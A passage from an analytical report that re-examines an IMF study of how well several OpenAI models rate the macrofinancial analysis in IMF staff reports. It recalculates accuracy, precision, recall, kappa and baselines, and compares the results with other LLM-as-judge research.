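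Definitions don't explain every difference in results, though. Both versions of *Reading the Fund* define tightening the same way, but the 2025 version classified 16 percent of 3,115 reports as neutral in the near term, or about 500. The 2026 version classified only 6 percent of 5,618 as neutral, or about 340, even though it also covers all the earlier years. Even allowing for rounding, more than 100 reports must have moved out of the neutral category between versions (calculated here). The newer models may have classified the appraisals differently, or the additional text may have shifted the results toward tightening. Amgalan and colleagues changed the models and the text at the same time, so their published totals can't separate the two effects.

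The comparison between the scanner and *Reading the Fund* has the same weakness, because the two differ in their definitions, and they also differ in their reports and methods. Applying both definitions to one set of reports, with the same models and the same text, would show how much of the gap could be due to the reading.

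## What 71–75 percent accuracy on ratings means

Ratings are harder to score than yes/no answers, which either match the economist's or don't. If a model rates a report 3.2 and the economists rate it 3.1, the numbers differ but the opinions are practically the same.

Ganum and Atashbar separate high ratings from low ones with a line at 3. Rating accuracy is the share of reports that a model puts on the same side of that line as the economists did. For the 2024 reports, it was 71 percent for GPT-4.1, 72 percent for GPT-5 and 75 percent for o1, which gives the headline range. Those percentages are 95, 96 and 100 reports out of 133 (calculated here), so the highest and lowest differ by five reports. GPT-4o, which the headline leaves out, put 78 reports on the same side as the economists, or 59 percent.

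### What the line at 3 does

Some invented ratings show how little the result can have to do with the distance between two opinions:

| Economists' rating | Model's rating | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 | Wrong |
| 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | Right |
| 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 | Right |
| 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 | Wrong |

Accuracy here measures only whether the model and the economists agree on whether a report is good, not how close their ratings are. A model that gives 3.0 where the economists gave 2.9 is marked wrong, even though the ratings are almost identical. It is marked right if it gives 2.9 to a report the economists gave 1.0, the lowest possible grade, because both ratings fall short of good.

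The overall rating is the average of three area ratings, so a very small difference in one area can decide whether a report counts as high or low. A report rated 3.0, 3.0 and 2.9 averages 2.97 and counts as low, but it would count as high if the last rating were 3.0.

This matters more if many reports have ratings close to the cutoff of 3. The paper doesn't list individual ratings, but the models' ratings cluster in the upper-middle part of the scale, where the cutoff is, so it probably matters quite a lot. Some of the errors behind the 71–75 percent are likely to be trivial, and some of the successes may hide real disagreement. Any list of reports that fall short needs a cutoff, and 3 is sensible on a scale from 1 to 4. But Ganum and Atashbar don't explain why they chose it or report accuracy for any other cutoff, such as 2.5, so readers can't check how far the results depend on the choice.

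### From percentages to counts

The paper gives accuracy as a percentage, along with three related measures called precision, recall and F1. Together these contain enough information to work out how many reports fell into each group. For o1 in 2024, the counts are as follows (calculated here):

| | Economists rated it high | Economists rated it low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 rated it high | 65 | 26 | 91 |
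| o1 rated it low | 7 | 35 | 42 |
| Total | 72 | 61 | 133 |

Statisticians call the 65 reports that both rated high true positives (TP), and the 35 that both rated low true negatives (TN). The 26 that only o1 rated high are false positives (FP), and the 7 that only the economists rated high are false negatives (FN). The measures combine these counts in different ways:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all reports = (65 + 35) / 133 = 75%
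- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 65 / 91 = 71%
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 65 / 72 = 90%
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 80%

Precision measures how reliable o1's high ratings are. Economists agreed with 71 percent of them. Ganum and Atashbar describe a false positive, in which the model rates a weak report as a good one, as "hallucinating quality". Recall measures how many of the reports that economists rated high were also rated high by o1. Economists rated 72 reports high, and o1 agreed on 90 percent of those.

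F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the smaller number than an ordinary average is. A model with 100 percent precision and 10 percent recall would have an ordinary average of 55 percent but an F1 of 18 percent, so a model needs to do well on both measures to get a good F1.

The same method gives the counts for all four models. The economists' 72 high and 61 low ratings are the same in every row:

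| Model | Both high | Only the model high | Only the economists high | Both low | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72 | 55 | 0 | 6 | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63 | 29 | 9 | 32 | 71% |
| o1 | 65 | 26 | 7 | 35 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 70 | 35 | 2 | 26 | 72% |

These are the only whole-number counts that fit every published percentage if each model graded all 133 reports. The number of reports in the paper's regressions varies slightly between models (from 542 to 544 over all years), so some models may not have graded all 133, and the counts could be off by about one report.

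The models made most of their errors on reports that economists rated low. When economists rated a report high, the models nearly always did too. When economists rated it low, o1 agreed on 35 of 61 reports, GPT-4.1 on 32, GPT-5 on 26 and GPT-4o on only 6. o1 was right nine times out of ten on the high-rated reports but a little under six times out of ten on the low-rated ones. An overall accuracy of 75 percent therefore overstates how reliably a model identifies weak reports, which are the ones a review most needs to find.

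F1 does little to expose this because it ignores true negatives, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy*. A program that rated all 133 reports high would have a precision of 54 percent and a recall of 100 percent, for an F1 of 70 percent (calculated here). GPT-4o's F1 of 72 percent is only 2 points higher than that, and o1's 80 percent is only 10 points higher.

Collot and colleagues, most of them researchers at Meta, recommend a different measure, balanced accuracy, for choosing between models that grade text. It is the average of the share of high reports that a model gets right and the share of low reports that it gets right. A program that gives every report the same answer scores 50 percent, because it gets one group entirely right and the other entirely wrong. For the 2024 reports, o1 scores 74 percent, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both score 70 percent, and GPT-4o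 scores 55 percent (calculated here). For the three newer models, these figures are close to their ordinary accuracy because the economists' ratings were split almost evenly between high and low in 2024, unlike in most earlier years.

### How close the ratings were

Splitting ratings at 3 discards most of the information in them, so Ganum and Atashbar also measure how far apart the two ratings are.

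For 2024, GPT-4o and o1 each gave the same overall rating as the economists on 5 percent of reports, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did so on none. These low rates mean very little, because even two graders who think alike will seldom give exactly the same overall rating. It is an average of three ratings, each with one decimal place, so it can take 91 different values between 1 and 4. GPT-4o was by far the least accurate of the four models but tied for the most exact matches, so exact matches are a poor basis for choosing a model.

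Near match rates are more useful. They give the share of reports on which the two ratings differ by no more than a stated distance:

| Model | Within 0.5 point, 2024 | Within 1 point, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 97–98% |
| o1 | 70% | 97–98% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 91% |

The figures in the last column are high, but 1 point is a wide margin on a scale that spans only 3 points. A program that gave every report a 3.0 would be within 1 point of the economists' rating unless that rating was below 2.0. The paper doesn't report how many ratings were that low. Even two graders who picked numbers at random, with every value equally likely, would be within 1 point of each other 56 percent of the time and within half a point 31 percent of the time (calculated here). Real ratings cluster more than that, which makes near matches by chance even more common.

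A half-point margin is a better test, but not a strict one. The economists' ratings for emerging markets averaged 0.49 points below those for advanced economies in the same year, so a model could be off by that whole gap and still score a near match.

The near match rates also rank the models differently. GPT-4.1 came within half a point of the economists' ratings on about five more reports than o1 did, but it was on the right side of the line on five fewer. So GPT-4.1 is the better grader if the user wants a numerical rating, and o1 is better if the user only needs to know which side of the line a report falls on.

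Ganum and Atashbar got similar results when they repeated the comparison for each of the three areas. Differences of half a point or more were slightly more common for emerging markets and low-income countries.

### Accuracy in earlier years

The headline range covers only the 2024 reports. The models did much worse on reports from most earlier years. The last two columns of this table are calculated here, by a method explained below:

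| Year | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Reports that economists rated high | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 47% | 50% | 57% | 46% | 46% | 54% (all low) |
| 2017 | 28% | 46% | 54% | 36% | 27% | 73% (all low) |
| 2018 | 28% | 49% | 63% | 38% | 29% | 71% (all low) |
| 2019 | 19% | 44% | 55% | 34% | 19% | 81% (all low) |
| 2022 | 27% | 56% | 59% | 44% | 24% | 76% (all low) |
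| 2023 | 53% | 74% | 74% | 61% | 47% | 53% (all low) |
| 2024 | 59% | 75% | 71% | 72% | 54% | 54% (all high) |

The paper gives two sets of accuracy figures for GPT-4.1 for 2016 to 2019. The table comparing the models lists 50, 46, 49 and 44 percent, which are exactly o1's figures, while a separate table for GPT-4.1 lists 57, 54, 63 and 55 percent. The separate table is almost certainly right, because only its figures are consistent with the precision and recall printed beside them. If so, the comparison table understates GPT-4.1's accuracy by as much as 14 percentage points. Someone probably copied part of o1's column into the wrong place. The same thing may have happened in the table of exact match rates, where the two models have identical figures from 2016 to 2022. Neither problem affects the 2024 results.

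The share of reports that economists rated high is not in the paper, but it follows from the measures that are. Call this share p, and write A for accuracy, P for precision and R for recall, all as fractions. Of the reports the economists rated high, the model misses a fraction 1 − R, so false negatives make up p(1 − R) of all reports. True positives make up pR. Dividing pR by the precision gives the model's high ratings in total, and taking away the true positives leaves false positives equal to pR(1 − P)/P. The false negatives and false positives together are all the errors, or 1 − A. Solving for p gives:

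p = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

For o1 in 2022, accuracy was 0.56, precision 0.35 and recall 1. Since o1 missed none of the reports that economists rated high, the formula reduces to 0.44 divided by 0.65/0.35, which is 0.24. Economists therefore rated about 17 of the 71 reports high.

A program that called every report low provides a baseline for the models' accuracy. In 2022 it would have been right on the 54 reports rated low, or 76 percent of the total, and no model came close. In 2017, 2018 and 2019 it would have beaten the best model by between 8 and 26 percentage points. In 2016 GPT-4.1 beat it by one report.

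Over all seven years, calling everything low would have scored 62 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 65 percent, o1 61 percent, GPT-5 52 percent and GPT-4o 41 percent (calculated here). The models clearly beat that baseline only in 2023 and 2024, with the best of them about 20 points above it in both years.

Ganum and Atashbar warn that accuracy can mislead when one group of reports is much larger, because a model could score well by always predicting that group. They seem to have been thinking of a model that rates every report high in a sample where most ratings are high. From 2017 to 2022, however, most ratings were low, which reduced the accuracy of models that tended to rate reports high.

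The baseline is a little unfair to the models for two reasons. First, it uses hindsight, since nobody could know in advance whether "all low" or "all high" would be the better guess. In 2024, "all low" would have scored only 46 percent. Second, a model can score below a constant answer and still distinguish good reports from bad ones. In 2022, o1 gave high ratings to all 17 reports the economists rated high and low ratings to 23 of the 54 they rated low. Always answering "low" would have missed all 17 high reports. o1 scored lower because its bar for a high rating was well below the economists', which is perhaps easier to correct than an inability to rank reports.

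### Why accuracy rose

The accuracy of o1 rose from 56 percent on the 2022 reports to 75 percent on the 2024 reports. Because the same model read both sets, the rise must come from a change in the reports or the economists' ratings rather than from progress in AI.

The share of reports that economists rated high rose from 24 percent in 2022 to 54 percent in 2024. Because o1 agrees with nearly all high ratings and far fewer low ones, this increase alone would raise its overall accuracy. If o1 had been as accurate on high-rated reports and on low-rated reports as it was in 2022, it would still have scored 74 percent on the 2024 reports.

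That calculation slightly understates o1's improvement. Its agreement with low ratings rose from 43 to 57 percent, while its agreement with high ratings fell from 100 to 90 percent. Applying its 2024 rates to the 2022 reports gives an accuracy of 65 percent. The additional high ratings account for 10 to 17 points of o1's 19-point rise in accuracy, depending on the method used (calculated here). They account for nearly all of GPT-4.1's rise. GPT-5 improved more, but they still account for more than half of its gain.

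Much of the rise in accuracy across report years therefore reflects higher grades from the economists. Ganum and Atashbar hypothesize that the grades rose because staff reports improved after the 2017 policy review and the 2022 guidance note.

Some evidence supports it. A background paper for the IMF's *2021 Comprehensive Surveillance Review* (2021) found "notable improvements" in staff reports since the IMF began mainstreaming macrofinancial analysis, especially in reports on advanced economies and in the coverage of banks and credit. It also found considerable room for improvement, and called for reports to include a clear overall view of systemic risk. The later jump also fits the timing of the IMF's new guidance for country teams, which was issued in June 2022. The share of high ratings doubled in 2023, the first full year afterwards. A change in the mix of countries can't explain the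 jump, because the share of advanced economies, whose reports get the best ratings, fell from 35 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in 2024.

But if the reports improved that much, the models ought to have noticed. The published figures also show what share of reports each model rated high (calculated here):

| Year | Economists | o1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 46% | 91% | 77% | 100% |
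| 2017 | 27% | 78% | 63% | 92% |
| 2018 | 29% | 79% | 65% | 90% |
| 2019 | 19% | 72% | 61% | 84% |
| 2022 | 24% | 68% | 65% | 80% |
| 2023 | 47% | 66% | 64% | 81% |
| 2024 | 54% | 68% | 69% | 79% |

From 2022 to 2024, the economists' share more than doubled, while o1's and GPT-5's hardly changed and GPT-4.1's rose by 4 points. This doesn't fit the hypothesis well. The economists may have become more lenient, or different economists may have done the grading. Reports may also have improved in ways the models can't detect, or the models' ratings may have risen mostly for reports already above 3, which wouldn't affect these shares. The paper doesn't give average ratings by year, which would help.

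GPT-4o came within 1 point of the economists' ratings on 44 percent of reports in 2022 and 77 percent in 2023. This measure doesn't depend on the cutoff at 3, so the gap between the ratings did shrink quickly, and the cutoff doesn't explain the change. Asking the same economists to regrade a few dozen reports from 2022 and 2024 in mixed order, without telling them the year, would show whether the reports or the grading standards had changed.

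The share of high ratings from the economists also changed oddly in the early years, falling from 46 percent in 2016 to 19 percent in 2019 while the IMF was extending its macrofinancial effort to more countries. According to the IMF, the effort began with 24 pilot countries in 2015 and grew to 67 in 2016, 128 in 2017 and the full membership in 2018. If the 35 reports graded for 2016 came mainly from countries already taking part, later samples would include more teams new to the task, which would lower the ratings. This is only a guess, but the models' shares also fell over those years, which is consistent with a change in the reports.

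### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders who never read a report will agree on some of them by luck. Cohen's kappa is a common way of allowing for this. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the general form, in which p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

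A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

For o1 in 2024, the observed agreement is 75.2 percent. If o1 had assigned its 91 high ratings at random and the economists had done the same with their 72, they would both have said "high" on about 37 percent of reports and both "low" on about 14.5 percent, for a chance agreement of 51.5 percent. The observed agreement is 23.7 points above chance, out of a possible 48.5, so o1's kappa is 0.49. Kappa is 0.42 for GPT-5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.11 for GPT-4o (all calculated here).

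*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists other definitions of chance. In the simplest, each grader tosses a fair coin, so chance agreement is always 50 percent. With that definition, o1's figure is 0.50 and GPT-4o's is 0.17, and the order of the models stays the same.

Researchers often describe kappa values in words. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors assess broken shoulders, uses a popular scale in which 0 to 0.20 is "slight" agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", and acknowledges that the categories are arbitrary. They are arbitrary here too, since GPT-4.1's agreement counts as "moderate" but would have been "fair", with a kappa of 0.39, if the model had rated one more weak report high.

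Comparing the models with others doing similar work is more helpful. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges of other models' answers, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On a benchmark called JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively better, GPT-4.1 picked the right answer 75 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.49, the same figures as o1 in the IMF test. GPT-4o managed 67 percent and 0.31. The best judges from early 2026 did far better, with Claude Opus 4.6 reaching 96 percent and 0.88, so the scores of the older models in the IMF test are a poor guide to what current ones could do.

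Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement was higher than kappa for every model they tested. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, which records people's preferences between chatbot replies, 85 percent agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Ties probably account for part of that gap, because the raw figure excludes cases that people called a tie. Still, o1's kappa is nearly equal to MT-Bench's, although a reader comparing 75 percent with 85 percent would expect a big difference in quality.

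*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of models that grade medical text, found that they agreed with experts 66 to 96 percent of the time in 13 studies, with a median of 83 percent. In one study, 80 percent agreement corresponded to a kappa of 0.59. The IMF's 71–75 percent would fall in the lower half of that range, but the tasks vary too much for this to be more than a rough comparison.

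Collot and colleagues argue that kappa measures whether two graders are consistent with each other, which is irrelevant when the right answers are known. That objection is weaker for staff reports, because the benchmark is itself a set of opinions. Their other objection, that kappa changes with the balance between the groups, is more serious for comparisons across years. For o1, kappa nearly doubles from 0.26 in 2022 to 0.49 in 2024, but balanced accuracy rises only from 71 to 74 percent (both calculated here). For 2024 alone, with the economists' ratings split 54 to 46, the two measures give similar results.

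### Where "75–80 percent" comes from

The paper uses "accuracy" for both ratings and yes/no questions, though Ganum and Atashbar explain that for yes/no questions they mean the exact match rate. A summary might therefore say the models were "up to 75–80 percent" accurate, a range that no single measure in the paper has. The 75 is o1's accuracy on ratings in 2024, and the 80 is roughly the exact match rate of o1 and GPT-5 on yes/no questions.

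The two percentages count different things. For o1, the 75 percent is the share of reports whose average rating was on the right side of 3, 100 out of 133. Its match rate on the yes/no questions is the share of individual answers that matched, about 4,290 out of 5,320. Only the ratings have a known baseline to compare with.

A third possible source of the 80 percent figure is o1's F1 score on ratings in 2024. Someone who saw "75 percent accuracy" and "an F1 of 80 percent" together could mistake them for the ends of a range. They are two different measures of performance on the same 133 ratings, and the program that rates every report high gets 54 percent accuracy and an F1 of 70 percent.

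## Newer models and better prompts

On the 2024 reports, the newer models' rating accuracy was 12 to 16 points higher than GPT-4o's. Ganum and Atashbar credit both the newer models and a revised prompt, but they introduced the two together, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

### The revised prompt

The main addition to the prompts was the set of economists' write-ups of weaker and stronger reports, with the economists' ratings and reasons. Including such examples, known as few-shot prompting, shows a model how much has to be wrong with a report before it gets a low rating, which is hard to convey in a definition.

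Ganum and Atashbar also let the models write longer justifications and asked for a confidence score with each answer. They tailored the guidance for some yes/no questions, mainly open-ended ones on which the model and the economists had often disagreed.

This tailoring may make the later results look slightly too good, because a prompt adjusted to fix disagreements on one set of reports is likely to work better on those reports than on new ones. The usual precaution is to set some reports aside only for the final test, but Ganum and Atashbar don't mention doing so. The effect on the yes/no results is probably small, since GPT-4.1 with the revised prompt matched the economists only about 1 percentage point more often than GPT-4o with the original one.

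### Separating the prompt from the model

To separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt, Ganum and Atashbar would have needed to run GPT-4o with the revised prompt or a newer model with the original one, but they report neither run. Their program could already process the reports automatically, so one more run should have been fairly easy.

The published results give mixed evidence about what caused the improvement. On the 2024 reports, GPT-4.1 got 17 more ratings right than GPT-4o but matched only about half an answer more per 40 yes/no questions. The examples of economists' write-ups applied only to the ratings, so we would expect this pattern if the examples accounted for much of the improvement.

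GPT-4.1-mini's ratings also leaned toward the top of the scale, much as GPT-4o's did. If Ganum and Atashbar gave it the revised prompt, that prompt wasn't enough to fix the problem in a weaker model, but they don't say which prompt they used.

*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) is a fuller comparison of models and prompts. It had 27 models grade 87 German law exam answers that legal experts had already graded, 71 in criminal law and 16 in public law. Each model received four versions of the prompt. The shortest contained only minimal instructions, and the fullest added a scoring rubric and a sample solution.

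They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for graded scales in which a disagreement of four points counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one. These are the results for six OpenAI models:

| Model | Criminal law, minimal prompt | Criminal law, fullest prompt | Public law, minimal prompt | Public law, fullest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
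| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.87 |

In criminal law, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 while keeping the minimal prompt lowers agreement by 0.01. Keeping GPT-4o and improving the prompt raises it by 0.08, and making both changes raises it by 0.42 (calculated here). Most of the gain therefore depends on combining the better model with the better prompt. If the IMF test worked the same way, it would be impossible to say what share of the improvement came from the prompt.

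GPT-4.1-mini also did no better than GPT-4o in criminal law, even with the fullest prompt. That makes it more believable that the mini model in the IMF test had the revised prompt and still graded like GPT-4o.

The comparison with staff reports is loose. All 71 criminal law answers concern one case, for which an instructor could write a sample solution. Nobody can write one for a country's staff report, but a rubric is more realistic. With a rubric and no sample solution, GPT-4.1 still reached 0.41 in criminal law, while GPT-4o reached only 0.11.

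Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, also changed one thing at a time, and found much less improvement. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5 referee the same 276 finance papers with the same three-sentence prompt, then checked which papers the top three finance journals published within two years. Both models' scores for correctness predicted publication, but their scores for originality and significance did not. They then gave GPT-4o a well-known guide for referees, which stresses the importance of a paper's question. Its significance scores still didn't predict publication, and its overall score stopped predicting it.

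Lu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is no more informative than GPT-4o about whether a paper matters. Their evidence is thin, because only 18 of the 276 papers were published in the three journals. The estimated link between significance score and publication was 0.39 for GPT-5, with a 95 percent range from about −0.2 to 1.0 (calculated for this report), and −0.14 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 could be much better at judging importance, and a sample this small might not show it.

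The referee guide failed, but other long prompts may still help, such as a rubric that explains how to award points and not just what a referee should care about. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of real-world financial tasks, a detailed rubric raised the correlation between a model judge's grades and human experts' grades from 0.20 to 0.62. The examples in the IMF prompt are probably closer to a rubric than to a guide, since they link particular write-ups to particular ratings.

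### Whether reasoning explains the gain

Ganum and Atashbar suggest that o1 did better on the ratings because it works through a problem before answering. It had the highest rating accuracy in 2024, but it beat GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, by only five reports, and that lead could easily be luck. In the repeated runs, about one in six of GPT-4.1's ratings crossed the threshold of 3. On 133 reports, that would be about 23 changes. If each change was as likely to help as to hurt, the number of correct ratings would typically shift by about five between runs (calculated here).

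Results for earlier reports fit the explanation even less well. GPT-4.1 was at least as accurate as o1 in every year before 2024, and GPT-5, the newest model and a reasoning model like o1, was less accurate than both.

On the yes/no questions, though, o1 and GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 by 4 to 5 percentage points in 2024, with all three using the revised prompt. So if reasoning helped, it helped with these questions rather than with the ratings that Ganum and Atashbar had in mind.

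*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), a study of models as judges, suggests a plausible reason for this. It found that reasoning helps when the judge has to check something explicitly, such as the steps of a calculation. Reasoning adds little when the right choice is obvious, and it can do harm by bringing in irrelevant considerations. Looking through a staff report for advice on mortgage limits is an explicit check, but deciding whether the analysis deserves a 2.8 or a 3.1 is not. These patterns come from a review of individual cases, mostly from other kinds of task, so applying them to staff reports is a guess.

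GPT-4.1 may also have done some reasoning. If it had to write its justification before its rating, the longer justifications would have worked somewhat like o1's intermediate steps. Ganum and Atashbar don't say which came first.

The cleanest way to test the effect of reasoning is to run the same model at different effort settings. Ganum and Atashbar ran GPT-5 at medium and high effort and got similar results, but other studies suggest they compared the wrong settings. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), the kappa of a later model, GPT-5.4, rose from 0.70 with no reasoning to 0.76 at low effort, then hardly improved at higher settings. If GPT-5 behaves similarly, it already had most of the benefit at medium effort, and Ganum and Atashbar could have detected that benefit only by including a run with little or no reasoning.

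The effect of reasoning effort also depends on the model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced about four times as much reasoning at its high setting as at its default. Its agreement with the reference grades stayed at 84 percent, while the cost of grading 200 proofs rose from about $7 to $29. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, agreement rose from 72 percent at the lowest setting to 84 percent at the highest. An organization would have to test the settings on its own documents before choosing one.

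### Evidence from models released after GPT-5

By December 2026, newer models had superseded all those in the IMF test. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with the newer models, so the best available evidence comes from tests on other long documents.

A newer model won't necessarily do better. On the law exams, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both agreed with the experts less than GPT-5 did when given the fullest prompt. GPT-5.1 also did worse with the rubric and sample solution than with minimal instructions. Al Zubaer and colleagues ran every model at its default settings, which may include different amounts of reasoning, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the newer models are less capable. But an IMF team that updated its model and changed nothing else could see a similar drop.

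Switching to another developer's model can matter as much as switching to a newer version. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers scored accepted papers at a machine learning conference 1.53 points higher on average than rejected ones. GPT-5's scores for the two groups differed by 0.87 points. Scores from a Llama model and a Qwen model barely differed between the two groups, so they were little help in predicting which papers the conference would accept.

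*ICBCBench* (2026) is closer to the IMF's subject. It tests how well AI agents write long financial research reports, and has other models grade the reports using experts' rubrics. The model judges' grades differed from human experts' by 12.20 points on average, while the experts differed from one another by 15.36. This is encouraging, although the comparison seems to rest on only 15 samples. A small average difference also doesn't prove that the judges can tell good reports from bad, because a judge could achieve one by giving every report a grade near the middle of the scale.

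*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on a newer model. Georgantas used GPT-5.4 to score 100 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, which had rejected half of them. A prompt of about 50 words did nearly as well as a system with a 2,200-word rubric and a second pass to check the first. With the short prompt, a randomly chosen accepted paper had an 80 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. With the full system the chance was 87 percent, but a difference that size could be luck in a sample of 100 (p = 0.09).

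The full system's scores typically varied by 0.7 points between runs on a 100-point scale, compared with 2.8 for the short prompt, though Georgantas measured this on only ten papers. The short prompt's good results are more credible because Georgantas founded the company that runs the full system.

Georgantas had also chosen a cutoff of 60 points in advance. With that cutoff, the full system had a balanced accuracy of 51 percent, about the same as giving every paper the same verdict, because it scored almost every paper above 60. The short prompt had a balanced accuracy of 72 percent, although the full system ranked the papers at least as well.

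Ganum and Atashbar's cutoff at 3 has the same effect. Examples of low-rated reports could have raised a model's accuracy just by lowering its ratings, even if the model got no better at telling strong reports from weak ones. The newer models gave far fewer high ratings, which is consistent with this. Ganum and Atashbar don't publish a measure of how well each model ranked the reports, such as the correlation between its ratings and the economists', so readers can't tell how much of the gain over GPT-4o came from better ranking and how much from stricter grading.

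## Why the models' ratings were higher and closer together

The models in the IMF test tended to give higher average ratings than the economists (optimism) and to use a narrower range of ratings (compression). A grader can have either fault without the other. A teacher who adds five points to every exam is optimistic, while one who gives everybody a B or a C compresses the scale.

Six invented reports show how each fault affects accuracy when a rating of 3 or more counts as high:

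| Report | Economists | Optimism only | Compression only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| B | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| C | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| D | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| E | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| F | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Average | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Accuracy | | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The optimistic model adds 0.4 to every rating, which lifts report C over the line. The compressing model halves each rating's distance from the average of 2.8, so report D falls below the line. The model with both faults gets B and C wrong. It matches the economists on the best report, but its errors grow as the reports get weaker, and it overrates the worst by 0.9. The real models' errors in 2024 were also mostly on the weak reports.

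Subtracting 0.4 from every rating would fully correct the optimistic model. The ratings from the model with both faults would still be compressed, with report A at 2.3 instead of 1.8. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) makes the same point about models that grade school essays. Two models can agree with human graders to a similar degree even though one shifts every score and the other pulls scores toward the middle, and subtracting a constant helps only the first.

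### How the models used the scale

Ganum and Atashbar chart how much more or less often each model used each part of the scale than the economists did. They don't publish the models' average ratings or a measure of their spread.

GPT-4o's ratings piled up at the top. A pile-up like this narrows the range as well, because no rating can go above 4.

o1 and GPT-5 clustered in the upper middle and gave few low ratings. o1 also gave the very highest ratings less often than the economists did, so optimism alone can't describe its grading. It looks more like the last column of the invented example.

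GPT-4.1 had the most balanced distribution of the four. It rated about as many of the 2024 reports high as o1 did, so its advantage lies in how it spread its ratings above and below the cutoff for a high rating.

### Testing compression with the regressions

The paper's regressions offer a way to check the charts. Ganum and Atashbar estimated what goes with a higher overall rating, separately for the economists, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5:

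rating = constant + (coefficient × feature) + year effect + error

A feature might be that the country has low income or that a specialist helped write the report. Its coefficient is the average difference in rating between reports with and without the feature. The year effect accounts for anything that raised or lowered all ratings in a given year, so the comparison is between reports from the same year. The tables below use the simpler regressions, which include one kind of feature at a time.

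The next table gives the gap between each country group and advanced economies. The last column is this report's own estimate of the standard deviation, a common measure of spread.

| Who rated | Emerging markets | Low-income countries | Standard deviation of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | −0.49 | −0.77 | 0.53 to 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.44 | −0.85 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | −0.19 | −0.41 | 0.31 to 0.39 |
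| o1 | −0.19 | −0.40 | 0.33 to 0.36 |

The estimates of spread use R-squared, the share of variation in the ratings that a regression accounts for. The gaps between country groups and the number of reports in each group give the amount of variation that comes from country income. Dividing that amount by country income's share of the variation gives the total variation. The paper doesn't report how much of R-squared comes from the year effects rather than country income, so each estimate is a range.

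By these estimates, the spread of ratings from o1 and GPT-5 was about 40 to 75 percent of the economists' spread, and the spread from GPT-4.1 was about 70 to 100 percent. The ratings from o1 and GPT-5 were therefore much closer together than the economists' ratings, while those from GPT-4.1 were slightly closer together or about as spread out.

Ganum and Atashbar write that the gap between country groups "appears to be narrower" in the models' ratings, and suggest that optimism brings the ratings closer together. The gap was narrower for o1 and GPT-5, whose gap for low-income countries was about half the economists'. GPT-4.1's gap was slightly wider than the economists', though the difference is within the margin of error.

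Relative to the spread of their own ratings, o1 and GPT-5 put low-income countries about as far below advanced economies as the economists did, by roughly one standard deviation or a little more. Their gaps were narrow because their ratings varied less overall. For GPT-4.1 the gap was 1.6 to 1.7 standard deviations, which suggests that its ratings followed country income more closely than the economists' did. It may have responded to something that tends to go with income, such as how much financial data a report contains, but the regressions can't show what.

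The models and the economists also tended to favor the same reports:

| Feature | Economists | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSAP in the previous five years | +0.41 | +0.47 | +0.29 | +0.23 |
| Specialized macrofinancial review of the draft | +0.50 | +0.45 | +0.26 | +0.21 |
| Specialist economist on the team | +0.32 | +0.25 | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| Consultation combined with a lending program | −0.40 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.15 |

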